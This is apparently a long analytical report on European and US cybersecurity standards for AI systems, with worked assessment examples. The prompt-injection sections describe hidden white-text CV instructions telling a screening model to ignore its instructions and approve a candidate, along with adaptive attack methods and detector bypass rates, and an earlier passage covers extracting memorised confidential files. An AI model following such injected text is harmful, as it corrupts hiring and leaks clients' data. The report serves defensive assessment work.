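- **Poisoning resistance testing:** testers add manipulated payslips to the training data, retrain the model and see whether its readings change.
- **Adversarial testing:** testers print patterns on payslips and count how many the model misreads.
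- **Confidentiality testing:** testers try to recover earlier applicants' payslips or copy the model by querying it.
- **Model or algorithm exploitation testing:** testers look for weaknesses in the model's design, such as a field that it gives far too much weight.
- **Composite and red-team testing:** testers combine methods, for example by copying the model first and then using the copy to design better patterns.

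Adversarial testing has the most detailed headings, including one on assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. These assumptions can decide the result. An applicant who uploads one payslip a year and learns only the final ranking has little chance of finding the right pattern of dots, but a former employee of the provider who kept a copy of the model can try a million patterns overnight. The assessor cannot use an attack success rate if the provider's report doesn't state which attacker the testers imitated.

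The clause ends with acceptance criteria. The table of contents published by CEN-CENELEC lists these criteria, the two test headings before them and the start of clause 12 on the same page. That leaves little room for limits suited to exam marking, housing, credit and every other high-risk use. The criteria are more likely to cover how a provider sets its own limits, but only the full text can confirm this.

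Clause 12 covers the documentation of the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests, and of the instructions for use. If each of these is recorded, an assessor can start from the clerk's check and find the risk it addresses and the test that supports it. The instructions are important here because the provider does not employ the clerk. Unless they tell the city that a person must read the payslip before it offers a flat, the check may not be done in practice.

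### When a technique is not reasonably attainable

The introduction sets out four principles for interpreting the draft. Principle 4 states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the measures do not guarantee protection against every attack. Under Principle 3, techniques are not equally mature or available for every type of system. Where a specific technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can therefore apply alternative measures, as long as it can justify them in the technical documentation.

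The standard probably needs such a rule. Without one, the drafters would have had to prescribe defences that do not work or make compliance impossible for many machine learning systems. But the rule lets a provider exempt itself, and for most high-risk uses the provider is also the assessor.

In the housing system, the justification can be sound. The provider first finds that 120 of 400 doctored payslips fool the model. It then trains the model on the known patterns. When the testers repeat the old attack, only 20 of the 400 work, but when they design new patterns against the retrained model, 116 work. The provider documents both results and concludes that it cannot reasonably attain a model that resists the dots.

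As an alternative, the provider requires a clerk to read the payslip before the city offers a flat, which means a few hundred short checks a year. To test this, it mixes 50 payslips that fooled the model into an ordinary pile without telling the clerks, who misread one. About 29 per cent of doctored payslips fool the model, and about 2 per cent of those get past the clerk, so roughly 6 in 1,000 get past both. The model is hardly better than it was at the start, and a tester who examined only the model would fail it. The justification still holds, because the provider tried the obvious technique seriously, chose an alternative that does not share the model's weakness, and measured the effect.

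Suppose a system ranks emergency calls by urgency, and some callers have learned phrases that move a call to the front. In tests, the phrases work in 35 of 100 calls. The provider writes, correctly, that no reliable defence is known for its type of model. As alternatives, it lists a public notice against misuse, yearly operator training on AI risks, and a log of every ranking. Each of these could count as a "measure" under the draft, which defines the term as a technical or organisational action to address identified risks. The documentation is complete and contains no false statements.

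After all three measures, 35 of 100 calls still jump the queue. The log may help identify the culprit the next morning, but by then a caller with a heart attack has waited behind someone with a sprained ankle. The provider has used a true statement about the state of research to excuse doing nothing to reduce the risk. An assessor who checks only whether a justification exists will pass this system. Asking for the risk with and without the alternative measures would show that they make no difference.

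The provider could also ensure that no caller waits more than one minute longer than if operators had answered in order of arrival. The phrases would still work, but this would limit the delay they could cause. If the provider rejects this measure because it makes the ranking less useful, it should explain in the documentation why that usefulness is worth the risk. If no alternative reduces the risk to an acceptable level, Principle 3 does not make the product acceptable, because it concerns the choice of measures and the AI Act separately requires the remaining risk to be acceptable.

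The phrase "not reasonably attainable" could also mean that no mature technique exists for this type of system or, more broadly, that one exists but the provider finds it too expensive. The preceding sentence in Principle 3 refers to maturity and availability, which favours the narrower reading. But under the Commission's request, CEN and CENELEC must consider the costs for small and medium-sized enterprises. An assessor can ask whether any comparable system on the market already uses the technique. If several do, the provider's obstacle is cost, and the claim that the technique is unattainable needs much stronger evidence.

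### The promise of "objective criteria"

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a given goal related to a vulnerability. The Commission had similarly required standards to include objectively verifiable criteria and test methods where applicable. Such criteria are hard to reconcile with a rule that accepts whatever the provider can justify. Under EN 1078, for example, a helmet that transmits 260 g fails even if its maker can explain why a lower figure was unattainable.

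The companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. The cybersecurity draft may use "objective" in the same way. If so, its criteria will add little to Article 9 of the AI Act, which already requires providers to set their own thresholds before testing.

Requiring a limit has some value even when the provider sets it, because a weak limit is then on record, though the provider can still choose one. The housing provider can write down before testing that no more than 1 in 100 doctored payslips may succeed, and its result of 6 in 1,000 passes. To pass, the provider of the emergency system would have to declare in advance that it accepts 35 successful attacks in 100, in a document that a market surveillance authority may later read.

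The numbers could come from profiles for each sector. In a white paper on AI Act standards, Galisai (2026) argues that general standards should define the process and the evidence, while sector profiles set thresholds and acceptance criteria. A profile for emergency services could limit how long a manipulated call may delay others, whatever model ranks the calls. This approach would suit risks without a mitigation particularly well, because people who run emergency services can judge what delay is acceptable even if nobody can say how robust a speech model should be.

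It is unclear whether a provider that relies on Principle 3 has followed the standard. If it has, the presumption of conformity might extend to an alternative measure that no standards writer has examined. The safer reading is that the presumption covers only what the clauses specify, and the provider must prove that anything else conforms. The Commission can clarify this when it decides whether to cite the standard, because the presumption can apply to only part of a standard.

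### The enquiry and the criticism

The draft does not currently provide a presumption of conformity. On 7 May 2026, CEN and CENELEC submitted it to enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies vote and comment. DIN collected comments in Germany until 15 July. The result of the enquiry does not appear to be public. The latest available catalogue record, from June, lists the draft as submitted to enquiry, with publication planned for 12 January 2027.

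The comments may not change the first edition. In October 2025, after long delays, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the AI standards ready by the end of 2026. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), if the enquiry result is positive, they can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. If they do this with prEN 18282, a national body that voted in favour but asked for a stricter Principle 3 would have to wait until the second edition for that change.

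The schedule leaves little time for delays. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven weeks after the planned publication date. Before citing the standard in the Official Journal, the Commission must also assess whether it satisfies the requirements it aims to cover. The high-risk requirements apply from December 2027.

Published criticism has mostly concerned the regulatory system around the draft. Casarosa (2024), in *The risk of unreliable standards*, objected that the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements lack detail, that ENISA has only an advisory role, and that standards may soon be out of date. Casarosa also wrote that Article 15 covers only the training of models and neglects attacks on systems in use, such as copying a model through queries. This last objection is weak because the final Act lists confidentiality attacks and adversarial examples, and the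 draft classes model theft as a confidentiality attack. The concern about outdated standards is stronger, because a new edition takes far longer to produce than a new attack, even though CEN-CENELEC has undertaken to start preparing the next versions immediately after publication.

Others object to who makes the decisions. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, concerned the transparency, inclusiveness and accountability of AI standardisation. In opening the inquiry, the Ombudsman noted that CEN and CENELEC have to make discretionary choices as well as technical ones, including what level of safety and fundamental rights protection is appropriate. How much evidence to require for an alternative measure is one such choice, since it affects how much risk applicants and callers bear.

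CEN and CENELEC reply that their AI committee has drawn the widest participation in the history of European AI standardisation, including small companies, academics and non-governmental organisations, and that the enquiry is open to all stakeholders. The Commission answered the complainant's written questions in January 2025 and met two of its representatives a week later. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

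## Baseline requirements from ETSI, the UK and NIST

In December 2025, while CEN and CENELEC were still drafting prEN 18282, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) finished EN 304 223, a standard on AI security. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has 13 principles and 72 provisions, which cover an AI system from design to end of life. Most concern what organisations do, such as training staff, keeping an inventory, recording where data came from, testing before release, logging what users do, and securely deleting retired models. None limits how often an attack may succeed, so an assessor mostly checks how an organisation works and learns much less about how well its model resists attack.

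The text began as the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which has the same 13 principles. In an earlier consultation, 80 per cent of respondents supported the plan to write a code and turn it into a global standard. ETSI published a first version in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), national standards bodies from more than 30 European countries helped gather feedback before the specification became a full European standard.

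### What "shall" means in a voluntary standard

In EN 304 223, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The standard is voluntary, but an organisation that claims to conform must meet every "shall" that applies to it. Only two of the six provisions on testing use "shall". They require developers to test what they release and operators to test before they deploy. Hiring independent testers and sharing the findings with operators are only recommended. A developer can therefore test its own model, keep the detailed findings to itself and still conform.

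Buyers can make the standard binding by writing it into contracts. *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a blog post by Hall from the UK's technology ministry, lists supplier requirements and procurement among the standard's uses. The standard has less weight in EU law. ETSI presents it as supporting the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions, but its entry in the Estonian standards catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations. Providers of high-risk systems therefore cannot count on it for a presumption of conformity.

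Three roles carry most of the duties. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators deploy it in their own infrastructure or maintain it. Data custodians keep the data intact and control who may use it. One company can hold all three roles. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system. ETSI defines the last group, "affected entities", as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems. This wording is puzzling, but ETSI presumably means those affected indirectly.

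### Passing on a threat that nobody has resolved

Provision 5.1.3-2 covers threats that developers cannot resolve. The developer shall tell the system operator about these threats so that the operator can use the information in its threat model, which is an analysis of who might attack the system and how. The operator shall then tell the end-users. The message should describe the risk, its possible effects and what to do about it, but this is only a recommendation, so one vague sentence is enough to conform.

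Besides telling people, the operator has a duty under provision 5.1.3-1.3 to apply controls to the risks it has identified. It may take account of the cost of the controls and its "corporate risk tolerance". Developers shall have contingency plans for risks that they cannot remove with an update.

ETSI's implementation guide includes the case of a law firm that combines an openly available language model with confidential casework. Suppose a software company trains the model on 600 of such a firm's case files. The firm acts for two bakery chains that want to rent the same shops, and has assigned a different lawyer to each. Models memorise parts of their training data, so the lawyer for one chain might get the model to repeat the other chain's offer. The software company can instruct the model to keep the files apart, but a persistent user may get round the instruction.

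The software company is the developer and has to tell the firm. The firm is the operator and has to tell its lawyers. This provision doesn't require either of them to tell the bakery chains, because the chains don't use the tool, even though they are the ones who lose money if an offer leaks.

A tester now logs in as the lawyer for one chain and asks 200 questions designed to draw out the other chain's papers, and 30 succeed. If the firm responds by e-mailing its lawyers a warning that the tool may reveal confidential material, 30 still succeed when the tester repeats the questions the next day. The warning may restrain a careless lawyer, but a dishonest one also learns from it that the tool can be used to get confidential papers.

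Alternatively, the firm could have the company replace the tool with one whose model has never seen the case files. When a lawyer asks a question, the new tool would search only the files that this lawyer may open, so none of the 200 questions would reach the other chain's papers. The underlying weakness would remain, since a model will still repeat what it has memorised, but this model would not have memorised the offer.

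Passing the threat down the supply chain reduced the risk in the second case but only moved it in the first. The reason for passing it on is that the firm knows which lawyer may see which file, and the developer does not. This reason does not apply when the recipient is no better able to address the threat than the sender. A lawyer who reads that the tool may leak can decide whether to use it but cannot fix it.

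Both responses satisfy provision 5.1.3-2. An assessor who wants to reject the e-mail would have a stronger case under provision 5.1.2-5, which requires the data custodian, here the firm, to ensure that the system's use suits the sensitivity of its training data. The reference to corporate risk tolerance favours the firm, because a firm can tolerate a good deal of risk when its clients bear the loss. The risks covered by the AI Act, by contrast, are risks to other people's health, safety and rights.

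The UK government advises that companies that only sell models and components, without developing or deploying them, are probably outside its code. If the software company had bought its model from such a reseller, the reseller might not have passed on the original developer's warning. Some of the developers' duties also apply less to open-source models.

### Checking five provisions

An assessor who visited the software company and the law firm might check the following provisions. The times are rough estimates for a tool of this size.

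| Provision | Evidence and effort | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.3-2: pass on unresolved threats | The company's notice, the firm's threat model and its message to the lawyers; half a day | The warning arrived | Whether the company disclosed every threat it knew of, and whether the firm did anything useful about them |
| 5.2.3-3: re-run evaluations on released models | The company's own results next to the published ones; several days if the assessor repeats them | The model behaves as published on those tests | How it behaves under other attacks |
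| 5.2.4-2: document public training data | A list of sources, how the developer obtained them and how the model uses them; a day to sample 50 entries | Someone can trace a web page that later turns out to be poisoned | Whether the data is poisoned |
| 5.2.5-1: test before release | The test plan and report; a day to read, weeks to repeat | Somebody tested the tool | Whether the results were any good |
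| 5.1.2-2: withstand adversarial attacks | Attacks on the whole system; several weeks | The system held out against these testers | How much resistance is enough, and what a better attacker could do |

An assessor can compare the notice of unresolved threats with a public list of attacks, such as NIST's taxonomy, and ask the company about anything missing. For example, if the notice includes leaked passages but not attacks that reveal whose records were in the training data, the company may have overlooked those attacks or may have a defence against them.

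In its provision on public training data, ETSI notes that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so the documentation helps with the investigation afterwards. The firm's assessor may not have this documentation, because the software company adapted someone else's model and may have no record of the data that model was originally trained on.

The standard has no pass mark, so a developer can satisfy the testing provision whether the report shows 0, 30 or 190 successful attacks out of 200. The developer can also choose both the attacks and the testers.

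Only provision 5.1.2-2 comes close to requiring a secure result. It says developers and operators "shall ensure" that systems withstand adversarial attacks, without a qualifier like the AI Act's "appropriate". Hardly any machine learning system could conform if this were read literally. A literal reading is also hard to reconcile with another provision that presupposes some threats have no solution, and with provision 5.1.3-4, which acknowledges that "a higher level of risk will remain" despite controls. Provision 5.1.2-2 makes more sense if "withstand" means that the system as a whole keeps damage within limits. The law firm's second tool might pass on that reading, but the assessor would still have to decide what the limits are.

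ETSI intends a companion specification, TS 104 216, to provide guidance on evaluating systems against EN 304 223. Shortly after the standard came out, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article from the British trade association techUK, described TS 104 216 as still in development, and ETSI does not appear to have published it since. Until it does, two assessors may reasonably ask for different evidence under the same provision.

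Another ETSI specification, TS 104 008, is already available. ETSI (2026) describes it as a method for automated, ongoing conformity assessment of AI systems that change through updates and retraining. It covers quality, safety, transparency and governance as well as security, so it doesn't fill the gap left by TS 104 216.

### The American approach

NIST has published no counterpart to ETSI's list of "shall" provisions. Its taxonomy of attacks and mitigations, AI 100-2, is voluntary, and Vassilev and colleagues state that it creates neither a legal requirement nor a legal defence. They deliberately do not address how organisations should decide whether to use a system given the known attacks, and they recommend no acceptable level of risk because that level depends on how the system is used.

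NIST's report on adversarial machine learning explains why mitigations fail in much more detail than ETSI does. Many machine learning tasks have no algorithm with proven security, so designing a defence is "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process". A provider also can't easily avoid the problem by placing a detector in front of a weak model, because detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly, according to a result by Florian Tramèr that the report cites. A provider that admits its image model is easy to fool but claims to have a reliable detector is therefore making a stronger claim than it may realise.

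Another result is that if a language model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Training might reduce the law firm's leaks from 1 answer in 10 to 1 in 10,000 in ordinary use, but an attacker who searches for a prompt that works may still find one. The result does not establish how long that search takes, so Vassilev and colleagues still recommend testing, which can close off many routes and make an attack take more effort than some attackers can manage. They add that organisations may also need other measures when they entrust a model with high-stakes decisions.

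They suggest that designers can assume prompt injection attacks will occur wherever a model reads untrusted material. Designers might then divide the work between several models with different permissions, or allow contact with untrusted sources only through narrow interfaces. The law firm's second tool takes the same approach, limiting what a successful attack can reach.

Like Bezombes and colleagues, Vassilev and colleagues find that results from different researchers often cannot be compared. They add that trying to break one's own defence is slow, and that many defences look powerful until new kinds of attack defeat them. Making a model more robust can also reduce its accuracy. An assessor who asks only for better resistance may get a model that makes more mistakes for honest users, so both robustness and accuracy figures belong in the test report.

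NIST is connecting the taxonomy to SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, by developing "overlays" that select and adapt controls for particular kinds of AI. An outline from NIST (2026) covers predictive systems in two settings, equipment maintenance and job applicant screening. NIST matches attacks in the taxonomy to relevant controls, notes which of these an organisation should already have, and adapts the selected controls to each use.

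Under one of these controls, organisations are expected not to deploy a model that misses the quality metrics they have set, which can include resilience against known types of attack. EN 304 223 has no such condition on deployment. A factory that predicts machine failures from sensor readings could set a metric that no more than 5 in 100 doctored readings may hide a fault. The factory chooses this limit itself, and the metric covers only known attacks, but if 12 in 100 hide a fault, the factory is expected not to deploy the model.

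NIST planned to release the first drafts for comment by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. On 20 October 2026, the January outline was still the latest text on the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The name had changed because an executive order in September told federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The overlays will be optional, and NIST invites organisations to adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them.

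### Good processes, insecure product

The main objection to checking processes is that an insecure product can pass. In the law firm's case, the software company can train its staff, document its data, test the tool and report the leak, and the firm can update its threat model and send its e-mail. Their files would then satisfy most of the provisions that an assessor can check from documents, yet 30 questions in 200 would still extract another client's papers. A bakery chain that heard its lawyers used a tool conforming to a European security standard would probably expect better protection. Hall's description of the requirements as "clear, testable" fits checks on whether the company sent the notice better than checks on whether the tool keeps information confidential.

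Defenders of the approach can reply that assessors can already check processes. Without dependable benchmarks, a universal pass mark would be arbitrary, and a new attack could soon make a good score worthless. Good processes stay useful for longer, because a firm with logs, a recovery plan and an earlier version of the tool to return to can respond to an attack that nobody had thought of at the time of the assessment. Notified bodies for medical devices have long relied on similar checks of software development.

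This reply justifies having no universal pass mark, but it doesn't justify having no measurements. The tester at the law firm found, without a benchmark, that 30 questions worked before the e-mail, 30 worked after it and none worked with the new tool. ETSI could use TS 104 216 to ask operators for such before-and-after figures and a limit set before testing, as the AI Act already requires of providers.

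## Prompt injection: assessing a CV-screening tool

A recruiter uses a language model to score how well a CV meets a job's requirements. The applicant has added a line in white text on the white page, telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter cannot see the line, but the software that extracts text from the file passes it to the model with the rest of the CV, and the model may follow it. This example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

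The EU AI Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use, and the provider of a recruitment tool assesses it alone. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues point out in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) that a company that builds such a tool on someone else's language model is responsible for the whole tool's compliance. The company therefore has to assess a component it did not make and may not be able to inspect.

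### Why SQL injection had a fix

Security engineers have dealt with a similar problem in databases. Many websites keep their data in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. If a website inserts the text from a surname box directly into a command, a visitor can type SQL instead of a surname, and the database will run it. Attackers have copied and altered entire databases this way.

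The fix is a parameterised query, in which the programmer sends the database a command with an empty slot and supplies the surname separately. The database treats anything in the slot as a value to store or look up, even if it is a valid command.

A language model has no such slot. It receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token is likely to come next. Developers can put markers around the CV and tell the model to treat everything between them as material to judge, but the model receives these as more tokens in the same sequence. They make the model less likely to follow instructions in the CV, though it still might. David C therefore thinks developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection the way they mitigated SQL injection.

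David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using its greater authority on the attacker's behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead. If too much risk remains for the intended use, David C writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". An assessor therefore has to find out how much risk remains in a particular tool and whether it is tolerable for the people who bear it.

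According to the NCSC post, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than ten years after researchers first described them, because few website owners had protected against them. David C fears a similar wave of breaches if companies now build language models into most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

### What applicants hide in their CVs

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged 2,030, about 1 per cent, for hidden text that seemed intended to influence screening software. In the collection that went back to 2019, the share rose from 0.6–0.8 per cent to about 1.2 per cent in 2024, then fell to 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025.

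In more than 90 per cent of the flagged CVs, the hidden text consisted of lists of skills, descriptions of experience, or requirements copied from the job advertisement, not instructions. The researchers call this "data injection" and count it as prompt injection, although the model does not treat the text as an instruction. Even a perfect barrier between instructions and data would not stop it, because the model would still read the hidden text as part of the CV and raise the score.

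General-purpose detectors did badly for the same reason. In a test set of 10,000 CVs, 100 contained hidden text. PromptGuard found 5 of these and PromptArmor found 7. DataSentinel found 87, but it also flagged nearly all of the other 9,900. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built two detectors that compare the text in the file with what a reader can see on the page. They estimate that the one that needs less computation was right for 86 per cent of the CVs it flagged. Its false alarms included watermarks and decorative text, so a tool that automatically rejected flagged CVs would reject some applicants because of the template they used.

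Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had models rank ten synthetic CVs for an IT support job to test the effect of adding a single sentence to one of them. When all ten candidates were equally qualified, a sentence praising the candidate moved the CV up by about four places on average on DeepSeek-V3.2 and by less than one on GPT-4o-mini. A sentence instructing the model to treat the candidate as superior worked about as well as praise on DeepSeek-V3.2 and raised the gain on GPT-4o-mini to 2.4 places. When the candidates' qualifications differed, the instruction lifted a less experienced candidate by 6.5 places on DeepSeek-V3.2. The study did not measure whether hidden text got anyone an interview.

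These experiments covered one job and two models that are no longer current, so the size of the effect may differ in a tool on sale today. The result for praise is still a problem for anyone designing a defence, because praise contains no commands for a filter to detect and does not need to be hidden from a recruiter, who would take it for ordinary boasting.

Baxi and colleagues also found that the gain shrank towards zero as more candidates added the sentence. Honest candidates can still lose several places when the gain is small. If eight out of ten equal candidates cheat and take the top eight places, they gain an average of one place, but the two honest candidates fall by an average of four.

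### Fixed and adaptive tests

The easiest way to test a tool is to send it a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed how misleading the result can be. They examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get answers that the developer has forbidden. The original tests of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence again, using adaptive attacks from four families:

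- **Gradient-based attacks** use the model's internal values to calculate which changes to the text would help.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains a second model to write attacks and rewards it for those that come closer to working.
- **Search** keeps the most promising attacks, varies them and tries again.
- **Human attackers** invent and refine attacks themselves. More than 500 people took part in an online competition.

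Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, change the prompt to make the user's real task stand out. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 per cent of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2 per cent, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Of four detectors placed around a model, three let through more than 90 per cent of adaptive attacks and the fourth let through 71 per cent.

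Nasr and colleagues compared automated search with human attackers on a subset of cases. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of them, while the human attackers collectively broke every one. They conclude that no such test can prove a defence robust, and that testers can show only that their best attempts to break it failed.

A success rate of 95 per cent under adaptive attack is a poor forecast of how many applicants will cheat successfully this year, because these attackers had far more computing power and knowledge than someone applying for an office job. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found no computer-optimised attacks among their CVs. But one skilled person can develop an attack and sell it to a thousand applicants who don't understand how it works. An assessor needs fixed tests to estimate what today's applicants can do, and adaptive tests to find out how much worse the result would be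 if someone made the effort to develop a stronger attack.

Results from November 2026 show the same gap. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for agents that operate websites on a user's behalf. The attackers used harmless-looking pop-ups, such as a request to sign in again. They could revise each one up to ten times after seeing how the defence reacted, which an ordinary criminal could easily do. They succeeded about 92 per cent of the time on average, across 10 set-ups for one kind of agent and 11 for another.

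Some current models resist prompt injection much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that single attempts on a fixed benchmark succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time. It also reports that, across 40 coding scenarios, an automated attacker that had learned from attacking earlier Claude models succeeded in 9.26 per cent of attempts and at least once in 31 scenarios. With an extra layer of detection, the figures fell to 2.05 per cent and 18 scenarios. The attacker had not adapted to Fable 5.1 itself, and one that had might do better. Without the extra layer, only 0.3 per cent of attempts succeeded against the older Claude Sonnet 5, so a provider cannot assume that a supplier's most capable model is the safest to build on.

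A supplier's figures for one use of a model are also a poor guide to its security in another. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, withstood all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical screen without safeguards, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded. None of these figures concerns CVs, so the provider of a screening tool has to run its own tests.

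### What a number of attempts proves

Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1 per cent, the probability of this result would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 0.049. That is less than 1 in 20, so the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts closely approximates this 95 per cent limit for any test of reasonable size in which every attempt fails. The limit is about 3 per cent after 100 failed attempts and 0.1 per cent after 3,000.

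A success rate of 1 per cent is still useful to an attacker who can keep trying. The probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent. A single applicant may have only one attempt per job, but an employer with 100 cheating applicants faces 100 attempts.

The limit holds only for attacks like those tested, so a clean result on 300 attacks drawn from last year's list shows only how the tool handles attacks of that kind. Testing Spotlighting with another 10,000 fixed attacks could have measured the 1 per cent more precisely without revealing the 95 per cent.

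The attempts must also be independent. Pasting one sentence into 300 nearly identical CVs is closer to a single attempt than to 300. In Anthropic's coding tests, the attempts were far from independent. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and with the extra detection 2.05 per cent of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 39 scenarios. The attacker did so in only 18, so the successes must have clustered in the weaker scenarios. A CV tool may likewise be easy to fool for one job description and hard to fool for another, so testers should spread their attempts over many jobs and CV layouts and report the worst results as well as the average.

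A small sample can give too much reassurance even when nobody is attacking. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues read 100 of the 61,151 CVs that both their detectors had cleared, and found no hidden text. By the same arithmetic, up to 3 per cent of the cleared CVs, or about 1,800, could still contain some. That is roughly twice as many as the two detectors had flagged in that group. The researchers sensibly describe their estimate of 1 per cent as a lower bound.

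### Fixed rules around the model

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes, as Vassilev and colleagues do, that a model may obey any untrusted text it reads. It proposes designing the surrounding system so that the text cannot trigger any harmful action. In one design, which follows a framework by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), a model turns the user's request into a short program before it has seen any untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program, and separate models without access to tools read the untrusted text when the program calls for it.

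If a recruiter asks the program to send the head of department a summary of ten CVs, the program fixes the steps and the recipient before any model reads a CV. An instruction hidden in a CV therefore cannot make the program send the files to a stranger, though it can still distort the summary.

This protection makes the system less flexible. If a CV mentions a portfolio on another website, the system cannot open the portfolio unless the program already includes that step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that users may need considerable effort to get a good template for comparing candidates. The loss of usefulness depends on the task, and should be small for a tool that only scores CVs, because it does not need to take new instructions from applicants.

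For ranking, they suggest giving each CV to a separate model that is allowed to return only a score or a few fixed details, such as years of experience. Ordinary software then sorts the results. A CV can still raise its own score, but it cannot lower a rival's, because the model that reads it never processes the rival's application.

Fixed rules cannot prevent this, because the score has to depend on the CV. They can force the model to answer with a number from 0 to 100, but 95 is a valid answer whether the model has judged the candidate's experience or obeyed a hidden instruction. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion that a model processing information from someone should have only that person's privileges. Applied strictly, this would forbid CV scoring, since applicants have no right to set their own scores.

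Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an applicant could also rise in the ranking by sending a particularly good-looking CV. If that CV lists a false qualification, though, an interviewer can ask the applicant to account for it. A hidden instruction produces a high score without making any claim that the interviewer could check.

### The threat model and the tool's privileges

Suppose a hospital receives 4,000 applications a year for office jobs. A tool scores each CV from 0 to 100, and the hospital interviews the 400 highest scorers. Before testing, the tool's provider sets a limit, as the AI Act requires. No more than 4 of the 400 interviews may go to people who got them by manipulating the model.

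The provider begins with the threat model, which describes two attackers. The first is an applicant who has copied a trick from an internet forum, submits one CV, and learns only whether the hospital offers an interview. The second is a CV-writing service that rents the same tool, or builds a similar one on the same language model, and tries thousands of versions before selling the best to its customers. Both want a higher score, but an attacker might also want to lower a rival's score or obtain other applicants' data. The threat model should include skills listed in hidden text and visible praise of the applicant, as well as instructions to the model, because a provider that considered only instructions would miss most of what applicants do.

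The provider then lists everything the model can read and do. In the first version of the tool, the model reads 50 CVs at a time and notes from earlier interviews, and it can e-mail candidates. David C advises developers to imagine the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. Here the attacker could reject rivals, invite friends or send the interview notes to an outside address.

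Scoring requires none of these powers. The provider changes the tool so that the model reads one CV at a time, has no access to the notes or the e-mail system, and can return only a number. This removes the worst outcomes before any testing and leaves the manipulated score as the main risk to measure.

### The tests and the compensating measures

The testers need to define a successful attack. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026), a defence and benchmark for CV screening, compares each manipulated CV with the same CV without the added text. This is better than counting how many attacks a filter detects, because an undetected attack that changes nothing does no harm. The provider adopts the method and selects CVs that normally miss the interview list. An attack succeeds if the added text contains no real qualification, raises the score by more than 10 points and puts the CV on the list. The testers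 also score the clean CVs several times to check whether the model's scores vary by 10 points without an attack.

In Barach's benchmark, filters alone let 16.7 per cent of attacks succeed, while a marked-off area for the CV reduced the rate to zero. However, the scores came from a simulated screener that Barach had programmed never to obey text inside the marked area. Barach acknowledges that a real model would respect the boundary only partly. An assessor who received the zero without this explanation might mistake an assumption for a test result.

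The provider runs four tests on its own tool, with these results:

| Test | Manipulated CVs on the interview list |
|---|---|
| Published attacks | 0 of 300 |
| Adaptive attacks, including hidden text | 90 of 300 |
| New adaptive attacks after the tool stops reading hidden text | 75 of 300 |
| The same new attacks after a recruiter has read the CVs on the list | 9 of 300 |

The first result would make the tool look secure. For the second, the testers know how the tool works and have time to refine their attacks. They practise on one set of CVs and measure the success rate on another, so that the result does not depend on quirks of the practice set.

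Expert testing is expensive. *Render Before Reading* (2026) studied a defence that turns text into an image before the model reads it. Seven expert testers spent 144 hours on the study and cost about US$20,000. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked against at least one model. A provider can spread this cost over all its customers, but a single hospital probably could not afford it.

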